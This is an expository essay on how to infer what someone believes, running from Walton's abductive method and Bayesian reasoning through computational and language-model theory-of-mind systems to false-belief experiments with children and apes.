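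In 1984 Robert Pargetter proposed to avoid these difficulties by inferring other minds as the best explanation of behaviour. Stemmer (1987), who rejects the proposal, describes Pargetter's example of a man with a deep cut in his hand. The man clutches the hand, turns pale, groans and says that it hurts. Pargetter concludes that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pargetter considers it implausible that God controls other people like puppets, that only my behaviour has mental causes, or that other people's mental states are entirely unlike mine. Since the argument does not depend on a resemblance to me, it can also apply to animals and to people who behave very differently.

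Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that we can't learn from behaviour alone that pain hurts, because we know what hurting is from our own experience. He thought that inference to the best explanation might be part of the answer, but that we still need our own case. Hyslop agrees, and adds that we can't check Pargetter's conclusion any more than we can check Mill's.

Melnyk's objection is strong for pain but weaker for the belief that a hull is corroded, because that belief has much less to do with how anything feels. The investigator will still draw on his own case, since he has to judge what someone with that belief would do and will probably start by asking what he would do himself.

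### Walton's method

Walton makes this reliance explicit in *A dialogue model of belief*, where one agent works out another's beliefs by a kind of simulation. This works because the two share forms of reasoning. The most important is practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal, sees that an action is a means to it and concludes that she ought to act. If the engineer turns down a free crossing on one ferry but pays to cross on another, the investigator can ask what she would have to believe for that choice to serve her goals.

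Walton's definition of belief as a stable state that guides action comes from Peirce's 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*. Peirce wrote that doubt is uncomfortable and we struggle to escape it, whereas we cling to our beliefs. His example was the Assassins, a militant sect whose members went to their deaths on their leader's orders because they believed obedience would bring eternal happiness, and would not have done so if they had doubted it. Walton finds ten properties of belief in Peirce's discussion and condenses them into his definition, which does not require a belief to be rational.

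To identify a belief, the investigator gathers a set of data and lists accounts that would each explain it. He decides which account explains the data most successfully, and concludes that this is the most plausible hypothesis. Anyone who doubts his conclusion can ask four critical questions:

- How satisfactory is the account in itself, leaving its rivals aside?
- How much better is it than the rivals?
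- How thorough has the investigation been?
- Would it be better to go on investigating than to draw a conclusion now?

Walton lists eight kinds of positive evidence that someone believes a proposition. To apply them to the engineer, suppose that the investigator's possible findings are all true. She mentioned her worry about the plating in March, a month before the announcement, and she crosses every Friday on another ferry. When questioned, she cited the official tests, then admitted to the corrosion and gave up the claim that passing the tests makes a ferry seaworthy.

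| Kind of evidence | Does it suggest that she believes the ferry is seaworthy? |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the proposition | Yes, she announced it publicly |
| Strong and emphatic assertion | No, she used the standard wording |
| Clinging to it in varying circumstances | No, she told her colleague something different |
| Resisting attempts to refute it | Not much, since she gave up an important premise |
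| Giving reasons for it when challenged | Yes, she cited the official tests |
| Maintaining it steadily, without expressing doubt | No, she expressed doubt in March |
| A habit of defending it or acting on it | None that he has found |
| Relying on it in pursuing her goals | No, she travels on another ferry |

Walton's negative evidence consists of signs that something other than belief explains what the agent says, such as insincerity, self-deception, hypocrisy or lying. A common sign of insincerity is that someone accepts a proposition in words but not in her actions, as the engineer seems to do. Self-deception fits this description less well, because if the engineer has talked herself into trusting the ferry, she arguably does believe that it is sound and has deceived herself about the evidence. Walton also counts inconsistency as negative evidence, though he allows that people sometimes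 have inconsistent commitments.

He adds a scheme for inferring belief directly from commitment. If someone is committed to a proposition, does not easily retract it under critical questioning and uses it as a premise in deciding what to do, we may conclude that she believes it more or less strongly. The engineer's commitment to the claim that the ferry is seaworthy meets only the first condition. Her commitment to the claim that the plating is corroded fits the conditions better, because she has stood by it since admitting it and it would explain her choice of ferry. The investigator can conclude, at least provisionally, that she believes the plating is corroded.

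One can challenge this inference by asking whether the commitment fits her other commitments, how easily she retracts it and whether something else could explain it. Walton would also ask what evidence she can give for the proposition, but that question seems out of place because it tests whether a belief is well founded rather than whether she holds it. The Assassins believed in their reward whether or not they could give evidence for it.

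### Four explanations of the engineer's conduct

Before comparing explanations, the investigator should check that the behaviour needs explaining. Cabrera argues that inference to the best explanation applies only to facts that need explaining, and that nobody has found a satisfactory general test for which facts do. A fact can be improbable without needing an explanation. For example, this week's lottery winner was unlikely to win, but somebody had to. A single refused boat trip might not need explaining either, but the engineer's refusal does, because she regularly makes the same trip on another ferry and had already said that the plating worried her.

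He considers four accounts:

- She believed that the ferry was seaworthy, and declined the crossing because she hates the sea.
- She believed that it was unseaworthy, and lied to earn the fee.
- She was unsure about the hull, but accepted for the purposes of her report that the ferry was seaworthy, because it had passed the official tests.
- She believed in April that it was seaworthy, and changed her mind when she later noticed the corrosion.

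The Friday crossings make it very unlikely that she hates the sea. A later change of mind would explain the crossings and her refusal, but not her remark in March. To explain the remark too, the investigator would have to suppose that something reassured her before the announcement and that she then became worried again. That is possible, but he has no evidence for it.

If she lied, that explains why she voiced her worry to a colleague, said the opposite in public and stayed off the ferry. Her later admission of the corrosion is then slightly odd, since a determined liar could have denied it. If she had merely accepted that the ferry was seaworthy, that explains the earlier facts equally well, and it also explains her answers. She would cite the tests because they were her whole basis for the announcement, and she would have little reason to keep insisting that they were adequate once her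 report was finished.

Acceptance therefore seems the best of the four explanations. It is satisfactory, but only slightly better than lying, which is a little less likely because many liars are not determined and might have confessed to the corrosion when asked. The investigation also hasn't been thorough if nobody has yet read the notes she made during the inspection. A note such as "passes, but I have doubts about the plating" would favour acceptance, while "not fit to sail" would favour lying. He should therefore continue investigating.

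Both of the leading accounts, that she was lying and that she was unsure, imply that she did not believe in April that the ferry was seaworthy. He can already be more confident of that than of either account. If that is all he needs to know, he doesn't have to choose between them.

Even this inference doesn't prove that the agent has the belief. Walton holds that conclusive proof is typically impossible, and that in many cases the evidence doesn't even justify high confidence. He adds that people are often unsure of their own beliefs even after introspection and discussion.

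### Spokesmen, liars and passing thoughts

Someone can produce most of what Walton counts as positive evidence of belief in a proposition without believing it. Suppose the owner employs a spokesman who privately thinks the ferry is unseaworthy. For years the spokesman has told everyone, emphatically and without expressing doubt, that it is seaworthy, and he has an answer to every objection. By most of Walton's standards, he looks more like a believer than does an honest engineer who trusts the ferry but readily discusses its weaknesses.

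Walton can answer that the spokesman's salary explains the evidence. The investigator can then look for situations in which the salary would no longer have this effect. If the spokesman stops defending the ferry on the day he leaves the company, or won't let his children travel on it, he probably kept defending it more because of his job than because he thought it was seaworthy. His practical reasoning is also weaker evidence of belief than it first appears, because he relies on the premise that he ought to *say* the ferry is seaworthy, and saying so serves his goals whether or not it is.

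A practised liar may foresee these checks. She can keep defending the ferry after the contract ends, and can travel on it herself if she thinks a serious defect is unlikely to sink it on any one day. If sincerity and lying would lead to the same conduct in every situation the investigator can find or arrange, both explanations fit the evidence equally well. He might still prefer one because it fits better with his background knowledge, such as how often engineers lie.

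The method can also miss real beliefs. During an inspection, the engineer sees a dark patch on the hull, takes it for a leak and reaches for her radio. A second later she realises it is a shadow. For that second she surely believed the hull was leaking, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why she reached for the radio. But the belief was neither stable nor hard to change, and she never defended it. Similarly, if the investigator relies on how easily people retract, an open-minded person who gives up a belief as soon as she hears a good objection will seem not to have held it.

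Walton could say that the eight kinds of evidence are not all necessary, but he also makes stability part of his definition of belief. A better definition would require only that a belief normally last until the agent thinks she has a reason to change it. The belief in the leak would then qualify, because it ended only when she saw the patch more clearly. The investigator can infer it with the general abductive scheme, by asking what would explain her sudden movement. He can't use the scheme from commitment to belief, because there was no time for critical questioning.

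### The best of a bad lot

All four accounts of the engineer may be false. Suppose the captain is her former husband and she avoids him. She would refuse to cross on his ferry but happily take another, whatever she thought of the hull. Perhaps a closer inspection had convinced her by April that the corrosion was harmless, so her announcement was sincere. If the investigator doesn't know about the marriage, he may carefully choose the best of his four explanations and still be wrong about what she believed.

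The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation in 1989 on the grounds that the best explanation we have considered may be "the best of a bad lot", and we have no reason to assume that the true one is usually among those we have thought of. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example of van Fraassen's. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He doesn't think of a mouse, and considers only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and the possibility that the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, but it is very improbable.

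Lipton replied that comparing a hypothesis with its own negation leaves no possibility out, since either the engineer lied or she didn't. But "she didn't lie" explains neither her announcement nor her refusal, so the comparison would favour lying however weak the evidence was. Lipton anticipated this and proposed an indirect comparison. If we rank a more specific hypothesis, such as "she lied to pay off a debt", above "she didn't lie", we should also rank "she lied" above "she didn't lie". Dellsén answers that we would still be comparing an explanation with something that explains nothing, and that adding a debt to the hypothesis doesn't make the comparison any easier.

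Lipton also argued that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen allows that scientists can rank the hypotheses they have considered. Lipton argued that to do this reliably, they need background theories that are largely true, and that they must have found those theories by thinking of hypotheses and ranking them. So they must be good at thinking of true hypotheses. Dellsén argues that "reliably" is ambiguous. If it means ranking hypotheses according to the evidence, people can do that with false background theories, because evidence can be misleading. Geologists once had good evidence for preferring fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. If it means usually ranking the truer hypothesis higher, then reliable ranking does require true background theories, but van Fraassen need not grant that scientists can do it.

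Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the problem lies in what the inference starts from, rather than in the inference itself. Even a valid deduction can lead to a false conclusion if we start from false premises. Dellsén replies that the man with the missing cheese starts from true premises. He infers that someone is playing a prank from the premise that a prank is the best of the explanations he has considered, and that premise is true. An inference that leads from true premises to a very improbable conclusion is bad, even if we don't expect it to be as secure as a deduction.

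A more modest defence appeals to background knowledge, which Cabrera thinks can narrow the possible explanations to a few serious candidates. Someone who distrusted all background knowledge would have to give up every kind of non-deductive inference. The defence works well for the cheese, since almost everyone knows about mice. It helps less with the engineer, because the investigator has a good idea of why people avoid boats but can't learn from general knowledge whom she used to be married to.

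In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey would instead make the rule more demanding. In one of his examples, a man finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two flatmates. He is angry with one of them and blames him at once, without considering the other. Davey would require an explanation to be the best of all those *easily available*, including any that the man would think of if he calmed down or could get by asking a friend. The investigator would probably have heard about the captain if he had talked to people who know the engineer.

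Being the best available explanation is sometimes not enough to justify believing it. Davey imagines looking for Bigfoot, a legendary ape-like creature, in a forest whose wildlife nobody understands. After searches by day and night, and with hidden cameras, the best available explanation of finding nothing is that Bigfoot isn't there. But the searchers know so little about the forest that their next discovery might make a different explanation the best one. Davey therefore requires that we also be justified in believing that the explanation would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

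Davey cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests to show how we could know this about rivals that nobody has thought of. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would very probably have failed the test had it been false. For example, a detective who establishes that the killer was under six feet tall can rule out every taller person without investigating them one by one.

The investigator could try something similar. Suppose the owner replaces the corroded plating and offers the engineer another free crossing, with the same captain on the same route. If she declined the first time because of the captain, the route or anything else unrelated to the plating, she would presumably decline again. If she accepts, the investigator has good evidence against all these explanations, including those he hasn't thought of. She might have reconciled with her former husband in the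 meantime, but that would be quite a coincidence. The test would not show whether she had lied in April or had been unsure, because in either case she might board once the plating was new.

Davey accepts an odd consequence of his rule. If an asteroid destroyed the forest, nobody could make any further discoveries there, so it would be easier to justify believing that Bigfoot had never lived in it. By the same reasoning, if the engineer died and her notes burned, the investigator might more easily be justified in believing that she had lied. That can't be right, since the investigator would have learned nothing about what she thought. He should ask whether his explanation would survive the questions he could have asked her had she lived.

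Davey also raises the worry that his rule may be unnecessary, because evidence strong enough to show that an explanation will remain the best may already justify believing it, without any appeal to its being the best. Dellsén prefers to keep the original comparison and draw a weaker conclusion, closer to Peirce's, that the best available explanation is the one to adopt as a working hypothesis and investigate further. The possibility of a bad lot is then no objection, because nobody can investigate an explanation they haven't thought of.

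This is reasonable advice for the investigator while he is still asking questions. But the harbour authority must eventually decide whether to suspend the engineer's licence, and a working hypothesis isn't enough for that because the authority needs to know how probable it is that she lied.

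## Weighing rival explanations with probabilities

The investigator can give the harbour authority a figure if he puts numbers on his comparison of explanations, which he can do with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. For each hypothesis he needs a prior, which is its probability before he considers a piece of evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

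P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

To find P(E), he multiplies the prior of each hypothesis on his list by its likelihood and adds up the products. The resulting probability of H, its posterior, becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

### The refusal and the son's crossing

Suppose he knows only that the engineer took a fee and announced that the ferry was seaworthy, and knows nothing of the corrosion, the remark in March or the Friday crossings. From his experience of paid inspections, he thinks it 70% likely that she believed the ferry was sound, 20% likely that she believed it was unsound and lied, and 10% likely that she was undecided.

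He then learns that she declined the free crossing. He puts the chance of that at 20% if she trusted the hull, since she might have been busy, 90% if she was lying because she thought it unsound, and 50% if she was undecided. Later he finds her young son's name on the ferry's passenger list. He puts the chance of that at 50% if she trusted the hull, 2% if she was lying and 15% if she was undecided.

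| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of refusal | Probability after refusal | Likelihood of son's crossing | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believed it was sound | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| She believed it was unsound and lied | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| She was undecided | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For the refusal, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.14, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.37. Lying now has a probability of 0.18/0.37, or 0.49, which makes it the most probable explanation, but the son's crossing then almost rules it out.

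The likelihoods affect the result only through their ratios. The refusal is 4.5 times as probable if she lied as if she trusted the ferry, and her son's crossing is 25 times as probable if she trusted it. The investigator therefore needs to know only how much less often engineers' children take a ferry when their mothers expect it to sink, not how often they take ferries. He can multiply the two likelihoods only if, whatever she believed, her refusal didn't affect whether her son sailed. Multiplying them would be a mistake if she gave up her place so that he could have it.

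The figure of 2% is also right only for a mother who knows where her son is. Perhaps she thought the ferry unsound, lied, and had no idea that his grandmother had taken him aboard. Suppose the investigator moves 0.05 of the 0.20 to this possibility. She would still decline the crossing herself 90% of the time, but her opinion of the hull would no longer keep her son off it, so the likelihood of his crossing is 0.5. The products for both pieces of evidence are now:

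- believed it was sound: 0.70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0700
- lied, and knew about her son: 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0027
- lied, and didn't know: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0225
- undecided: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0075

They add up to 0.1027, and the two kinds of lying account for 0.0252 of that, or about 25%. The chance that she thought the ferry unsound has therefore risen from about 4% to about 25%, although he has no new evidence and gave lying the same 20% prior as before. The two observations together now count slightly in favour of lying, when they had seemed to count heavily against it.

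The bad-lot objection applies to this method too, because the calculation divides all the probability among the hypotheses he has listed. He could reserve some for "something else", but he would have no idea how probable her refusal would be if that were true. The second calculation does give him a good question to ask next, which is whether she knew that her son was aboard. If she did, the chance that she lied falls back to a few per cent.

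### Whether explaining well makes a hypothesis more probable

In this calculation, the investigator asked only how probable her refusal would be if she had lied, not how well a lie would *explain* it. William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatory quality is irrelevant as evidence. On their view, once he has settled on the probabilities, learning that a lie would also explain the refusal gives him no reason to change them. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that explanatory quality is relevant, and the dispute continues.

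Van Fraassen had already raised two objections to giving good explanations extra credit, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is that a better explanation has to be more informative, and a more informative claim has more ways to be false. This is clearly right when one hypothesis adds detail to another. "She lied to pay off a debt" can't be more probable than "she lied". But "she lied" and "she was undecided" are rivals, and neither adds detail to the other, so we can't use the objection to decide which is more probable.

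His other objection is that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule to favour good explanations will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the investigator always adds ten percentage points to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Before he hears about the free crossing, he thinks there is a 37% chance that the engineer declined it, and a 49% chance that she lied if she did decline. A bookmaker offers him two deals, both of which he considers fair:

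- He sells the bookmaker, for £49, a ticket that pays £100 if she lied. They will cancel the sale if she accepted the crossing.
- He pays £3.70 for a ticket that pays £10 if she declined.

If she declined, his probability that she lied rises to 59%, so he buys back the first ticket for £59, which he now thinks is a fair price. He has lost £10 on that ticket and won £10 on the other, which cost him £3.70, so he is £3.70 down overall. If she accepted, the first sale is cancelled, but he has still spent £3.70 on the other ticket and loses the same amount.

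Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that such a loss might be worth accepting for some other benefit. Igor Douven and others have found that rules favouring good explanations can, on average, give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule does. Douven also points out that a person's losses depend on how she chooses bets as well as on how she revises her probabilities, and he has described a combination of rules that avoids the trap. In another study, he found that people who gave more weight to explanation tended to make more accurate probability judgements. These replies make it hard to dismiss such rules as irrational, but they don't show how large a bonus the investigator should give.

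Lipton proposed a more modest role for explanation, in which people follow Bayes' rule but use explanatory considerations to choose the probabilities they put into it. The obvious way to do this is to give the best explanation the highest prior. But most Bayesians permit any priors that obey the laws of probability, so someone who cares nothing for explanation may already give the best explanation a high prior for no reason. It is unclear what Lipton would have that person do differently.

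Jonathan Weisberg suggested using explanatory considerations to decide how to divide up the possibilities before giving each an equal share. The division affects the result. If the investigator gives his three original hypotheses a third each, the probability that the engineer believed the ferry was sound is 52% after the same two observations. If he first splits the probability equally between "she believed it was sound" and "she didn't", and then splits the second half equally between lying and being undecided, the result is 68%. Weisberg admits that he can't yet say exactly how explanatory considerations would choose between such divisions.

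Several philosophers, including Lipton and Dellsén, treat explanation as a rough guide to priors and likelihoods that people would otherwise have to guess. A strict Bayesian might object to calculating with guesses unless there will be enough evidence to correct them, but that is little use to an investigator who must make a decision from two observations. He arrived at the 2% by imagining what a mother who expected the ferry to sink would do, and he thought of the grandmother only by asking how such a mother's son could have come to be aboard. Both steps involved thinking about explanations, although the formula has no term for explanation.

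### Working backwards from a model of a rational agent

A computer can do the same calculation if someone supplies a model of how agents choose. The best-known example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants watch a hungry student, shown as a small triangle, leave his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns round and goes back to the Korean one.

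Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. To reproduce this inference, Baker and colleagues assumed that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans a route that balances the value of each truck against a small cost per step. Their program then applies Bayes' rule to the student himself. For a single action, the probability of a combination of beliefs, desires and perceptions is proportional to the product of four terms:

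- the prior probability of his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation
- the probability of what he sees, given the situation
- the probability of his new beliefs, given what he sees and believed before
- the probability of his action, given his new beliefs and his desires

The last term allows for mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power β times its expected value. A β of 2.5 best fitted people's judgements in this experiment. At that value, the student is about 12 times as likely to choose an action as one worth a unit less.

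Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the participants' average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
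| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Only the full model did well on both. A model that used only direction did about as well on beliefs, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred the positions of three food carts that only the student could see, based on how he searched for them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a model that used only direction.

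The predictions were less accurate for beliefs than for desires partly because people's belief ratings varied more. Small changes in the layout of the buildings hardly affected what people thought the student wanted, but did affect what they thought he had believed. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier report on the experiment, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) suggest a more general reason, which is that actions show desires more directly than beliefs. When someone wants a drink, her hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

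These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. They don't measure accuracy about the student's beliefs, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had none. The experiments are good evidence that people attribute beliefs roughly as the model does, but whether those attributions are correct depends on whether real agents plan as the model assumes. Baker and colleagues think people probably do when they walk towards food, but accept that observers may wrongly expect the same rationality in other situations. They left five further scenarios out of their main analysis because the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires would make sensible. In the earlier report, such scenarios had produced most of the largest errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the model could not have learned from behaviour alone how rational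 the student was.

### Programs that reason from rules

Other researchers have automated abductive inference using logic instead of probabilities. *Programming Mental State Abduction* (Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer, 2011) considers software agents that follow rules of the form "if you have this goal and believe this, carry out this plan". An observer who knows the rules can work back from an agent's actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. Suppose a guard in a computer game has two rules. If it wants to protect the treasure and believes that there is a thief, it picks up its torch and goes to the vault. If it wants to go home and believes that its shift is over, it picks up its torch and goes to the gate. When the guard picks up its torch, the observer can infer only that it has one of these two pairs of goal and belief. When it turns towards the vault, the observer can infer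 that it wants to protect the treasure and believes that there is a thief.

The method lists every explanation that fits, without ranking them. It also works only if the observer sees all of the agent's actions and the agent follows one plan at a time. Langley's *Abductive understanding of dialogues about joint activities* describes UMBRA, a program that can work with incomplete observations. It builds an explanation of a conversation step by step, and in tests it accurately inferred the speakers' beliefs and goals even when some of their remarks were missing.

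Agents can also use such inferences to learn about the world. Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming*, tested a program called TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of tokens to give one another hints. When another player acts, a TomAbd agent temporarily replaces its own beliefs with those it thinks the other player has. It works out what that player must have believed to choose the action, discards explanations that contradict what it already knows, and adds the rest to its own beliefs. An agent that receives a hint can therefore infer something about its own cards from its partner's decision to give that hint. Teams that reasoned this way scored significantly higher than teams that didn't.

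Booth and Nittka, in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, start from what an agent has been told and some of what it did and did not believe afterwards. They assume that the agent has a core belief it never gives up. It forms its other beliefs by going through what it has been told, most recent first, and accepting each item that is consistent with what it has already accepted. Suppose the engineer hears that the pumps run every night and then believes that the hull leaks. She may already have believed that if the pumps ran every night, the hull must leak. When several initial states would explain the observations, Booth and Nittka prefer the one that assumes least about her.

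Their system cannot explain some observations. If the engineer hears that the pumps run every night and then neither believes nor disbelieves it, no initial state will account for this, because the system assumes that an agent either accepts or rejects what it hears. People often suspend judgement, so the fault would lie in the model rather than the engineer. Each of these programs, like the food-truck model, depends on knowing in advance how the agent reasons. Designers usually know this about software they wrote themselves, but the investigator does not know it about the engineer.

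### Asking a language model for the hypotheses and numbers

Until recently, researchers also had to list the possible beliefs and goals by hand, which confined these methods to small, artificial worlds. *CEMIR vs. FISER* is among the recent papers that identify this limitation, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to remove it by having a language model propose the hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods.

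Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this on a version of the food-truck task. An agent passes a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that a Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. The language model GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each starting with a probability of 5%. When GPT-4o assigned the final probabilities directly, it gave only 1.2% to the correct hypothesis, that the agent liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When it estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis and a program applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, the correct hypothesis received 48.4%. Two methods that had the model reason or reflect repeatedly raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating.

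A robot can use the same approach to work with a person whose plan it can't see. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a human builder would do under each possible design, and the system compares these predictions with what the builder does.

Someone still has to decide which mental states to include in the model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes that people have something like a programming language for describing agents, in which they write a new model for each situation. In one of its examples, Zoe guesses which bar Ali will choose, finds him there and concludes that he probably works nearby. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes such models automatically. It starts with as few mental states as possible and adds more if the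 answer remains uncertain. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then uses them in a bouquet. The system at first gives a 50% chance that she believes the roses are fresh, so it adds her goal and her action to the model. Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone.

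Zhang and colleagues report that their system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a relevant mental state. It can also stop too early, because it needs only to reach a confidence threshold, even if it has not considered everything relevant. In the Kavya example, the investigator's first calculation gave an 86% chance that the engineer trusted the ferry, which would already meet the threshold. A system that stopped there would never have considered whether she knew about her son.

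In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) deal with this kind of mistake by keeping a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done. In their opening example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he looks there and finds nothing. Jessica was trying to help if she believed what she said, but she was probably misleading him if she believed the magazine was on the table. Liao and colleagues tested their system on 50 scenarios, varying where an object moved and who saw it move. The system was always right about where the object was, with or without the separate records, but the records raised its accuracy about the beliefs of characters who had not seen the move from 22% to 99%.

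All three systems ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from the same methods. An observer who uses a language model still needs to know how the agent reasons, because the model replaces a researcher's explicit assumptions with whatever it has learned about behaviour, mostly from text that people wrote. That may be a reasonable guide to what a mother would do about an unsafe ferry, but the observer would need separate evidence that the estimates apply to an animal or another machine.

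## Testing agents that cannot be questioned

Researchers cannot question a chimpanzee or explain a scoring rule to a baby. To find out what such an agent believes, they have to create situations in which it would behave differently if it held the belief than if a rival explanation were true. Much of this work concerns beliefs about what somebody else believes, which are an unusually difficult case. For example, a chimpanzee that predicts a keeper will look for a banana in a certain box may think the keeper believes the banana is there, or it may only know where the banana is.

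### Sarah's photographs

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a 14-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah four short films of a man trying to get bananas. In one they hung out of reach, and in another a box loaded with cement blocks stood in his way. The experimenters froze each film near the end and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed him doing something that would solve the problem. She chose that photograph 21 times out of 24, and all three of her mistakes were on the film with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it.

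Premack and Woodruff also considered other explanations. Sarah could not have been matching objects in the films to objects in the photographs, because the same objects appeared in all of them. But she might have chosen what she would have done in the man's place. To test this, they remade the films with two actors, Keith, whom Sarah liked, and Bill, whom she apparently didn't. She could choose between photographs of success and of failure, usually a mishap. She chose success for Keith eight times out of eight, but for Bill only twice out of eight, so she wasn't simply choosing what she would have done herself. However, she could have enjoyed seeing Bill fall over a box without having any idea what he believed.

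According to an Open University course, Daniel Dennett and several other philosophers independently objected that Sarah might have solved the problems herself and chosen the photographs that matched her solutions. The man's beliefs about the bananas were true, so she could have predicted what he would do from the facts alone. Dennett and others proposed tests that involve false beliefs instead. A man who wrongly thinks the bananas are in a certain box will look there, and an observer who predicts this can't be relying only on where the bananas are.

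### Where Maxi will look

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into an experiment in 1983. They told children aged three to nine a story, which PsyBlog summarises. Maxi sees his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, she moves it to a green cupboard. The psychologists then asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came back. Children usually start to answer "the blue cupboard" at around four, and younger ones tend to say "the green cupboard".

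A child who understands false belief may still give a wrong answer. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the chocolate being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now.

A right answer is ambiguous too. The psychologist William Fabricius suspects that many four- and five-year-olds use a cruder rule, that people who didn't see what happened will get it wrong. With only two places to look, this rule gives the same answer as understanding Maxi's belief, so Fabricius and his colleagues added a third place, a red box that never contains the chocolate.

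| What the child goes by | Answer with two boxes | Answer with three boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chocolate is | Green | Green |
| Where Maxi thinks it is | Blue | Blue |
| "He didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" | Blue | Blue or red |

Medical Xpress (2021) reports that young children chose blue half the time and red the other half, as the crude rule predicts. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss the related puzzle that children who can pass the ordinary task sometimes do badly on control versions in which the character has a true belief. This result seems to support the view that the children are using a shortcut.

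### Measuring where infants and apes look

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this in 2005 to test 15-month-olds. The infants first watched a woman hide a toy in a green box and then reach into it on two later occasions (Scott et al., 2010). The toy then moved to a yellow box. If the woman had not seen it move, the infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box; if she had, they looked longer when she reached into the green one. Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected the woman to act on her belief, whether it was true or false (University of Illinois, *Bright Babies*, 2005).

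Other researchers record where someone looks just before an actor does something. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) used this method with 41 apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans). The apes watched films in which a person dressed as King Kong hid behind one of two hay bales while a man watched. In one version, King Kong moved to the other bale before the man left. In another, he moved after the man left. In both, King Kong had run away by the time the man came back to look for him. According to Scientific American's *Chimps May Be Capable of Comprehending the Minds of Others*, the apes tended to look at the bale where the man had last seen King Kong.

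This design rules out several simpler explanations. The apes weren't looking at King Kong's actual position, because he had gone. They also couldn't have been looking just at the last bale he had used, because in the second version the man had last seen him at the first bale.

### When the results did not repeat

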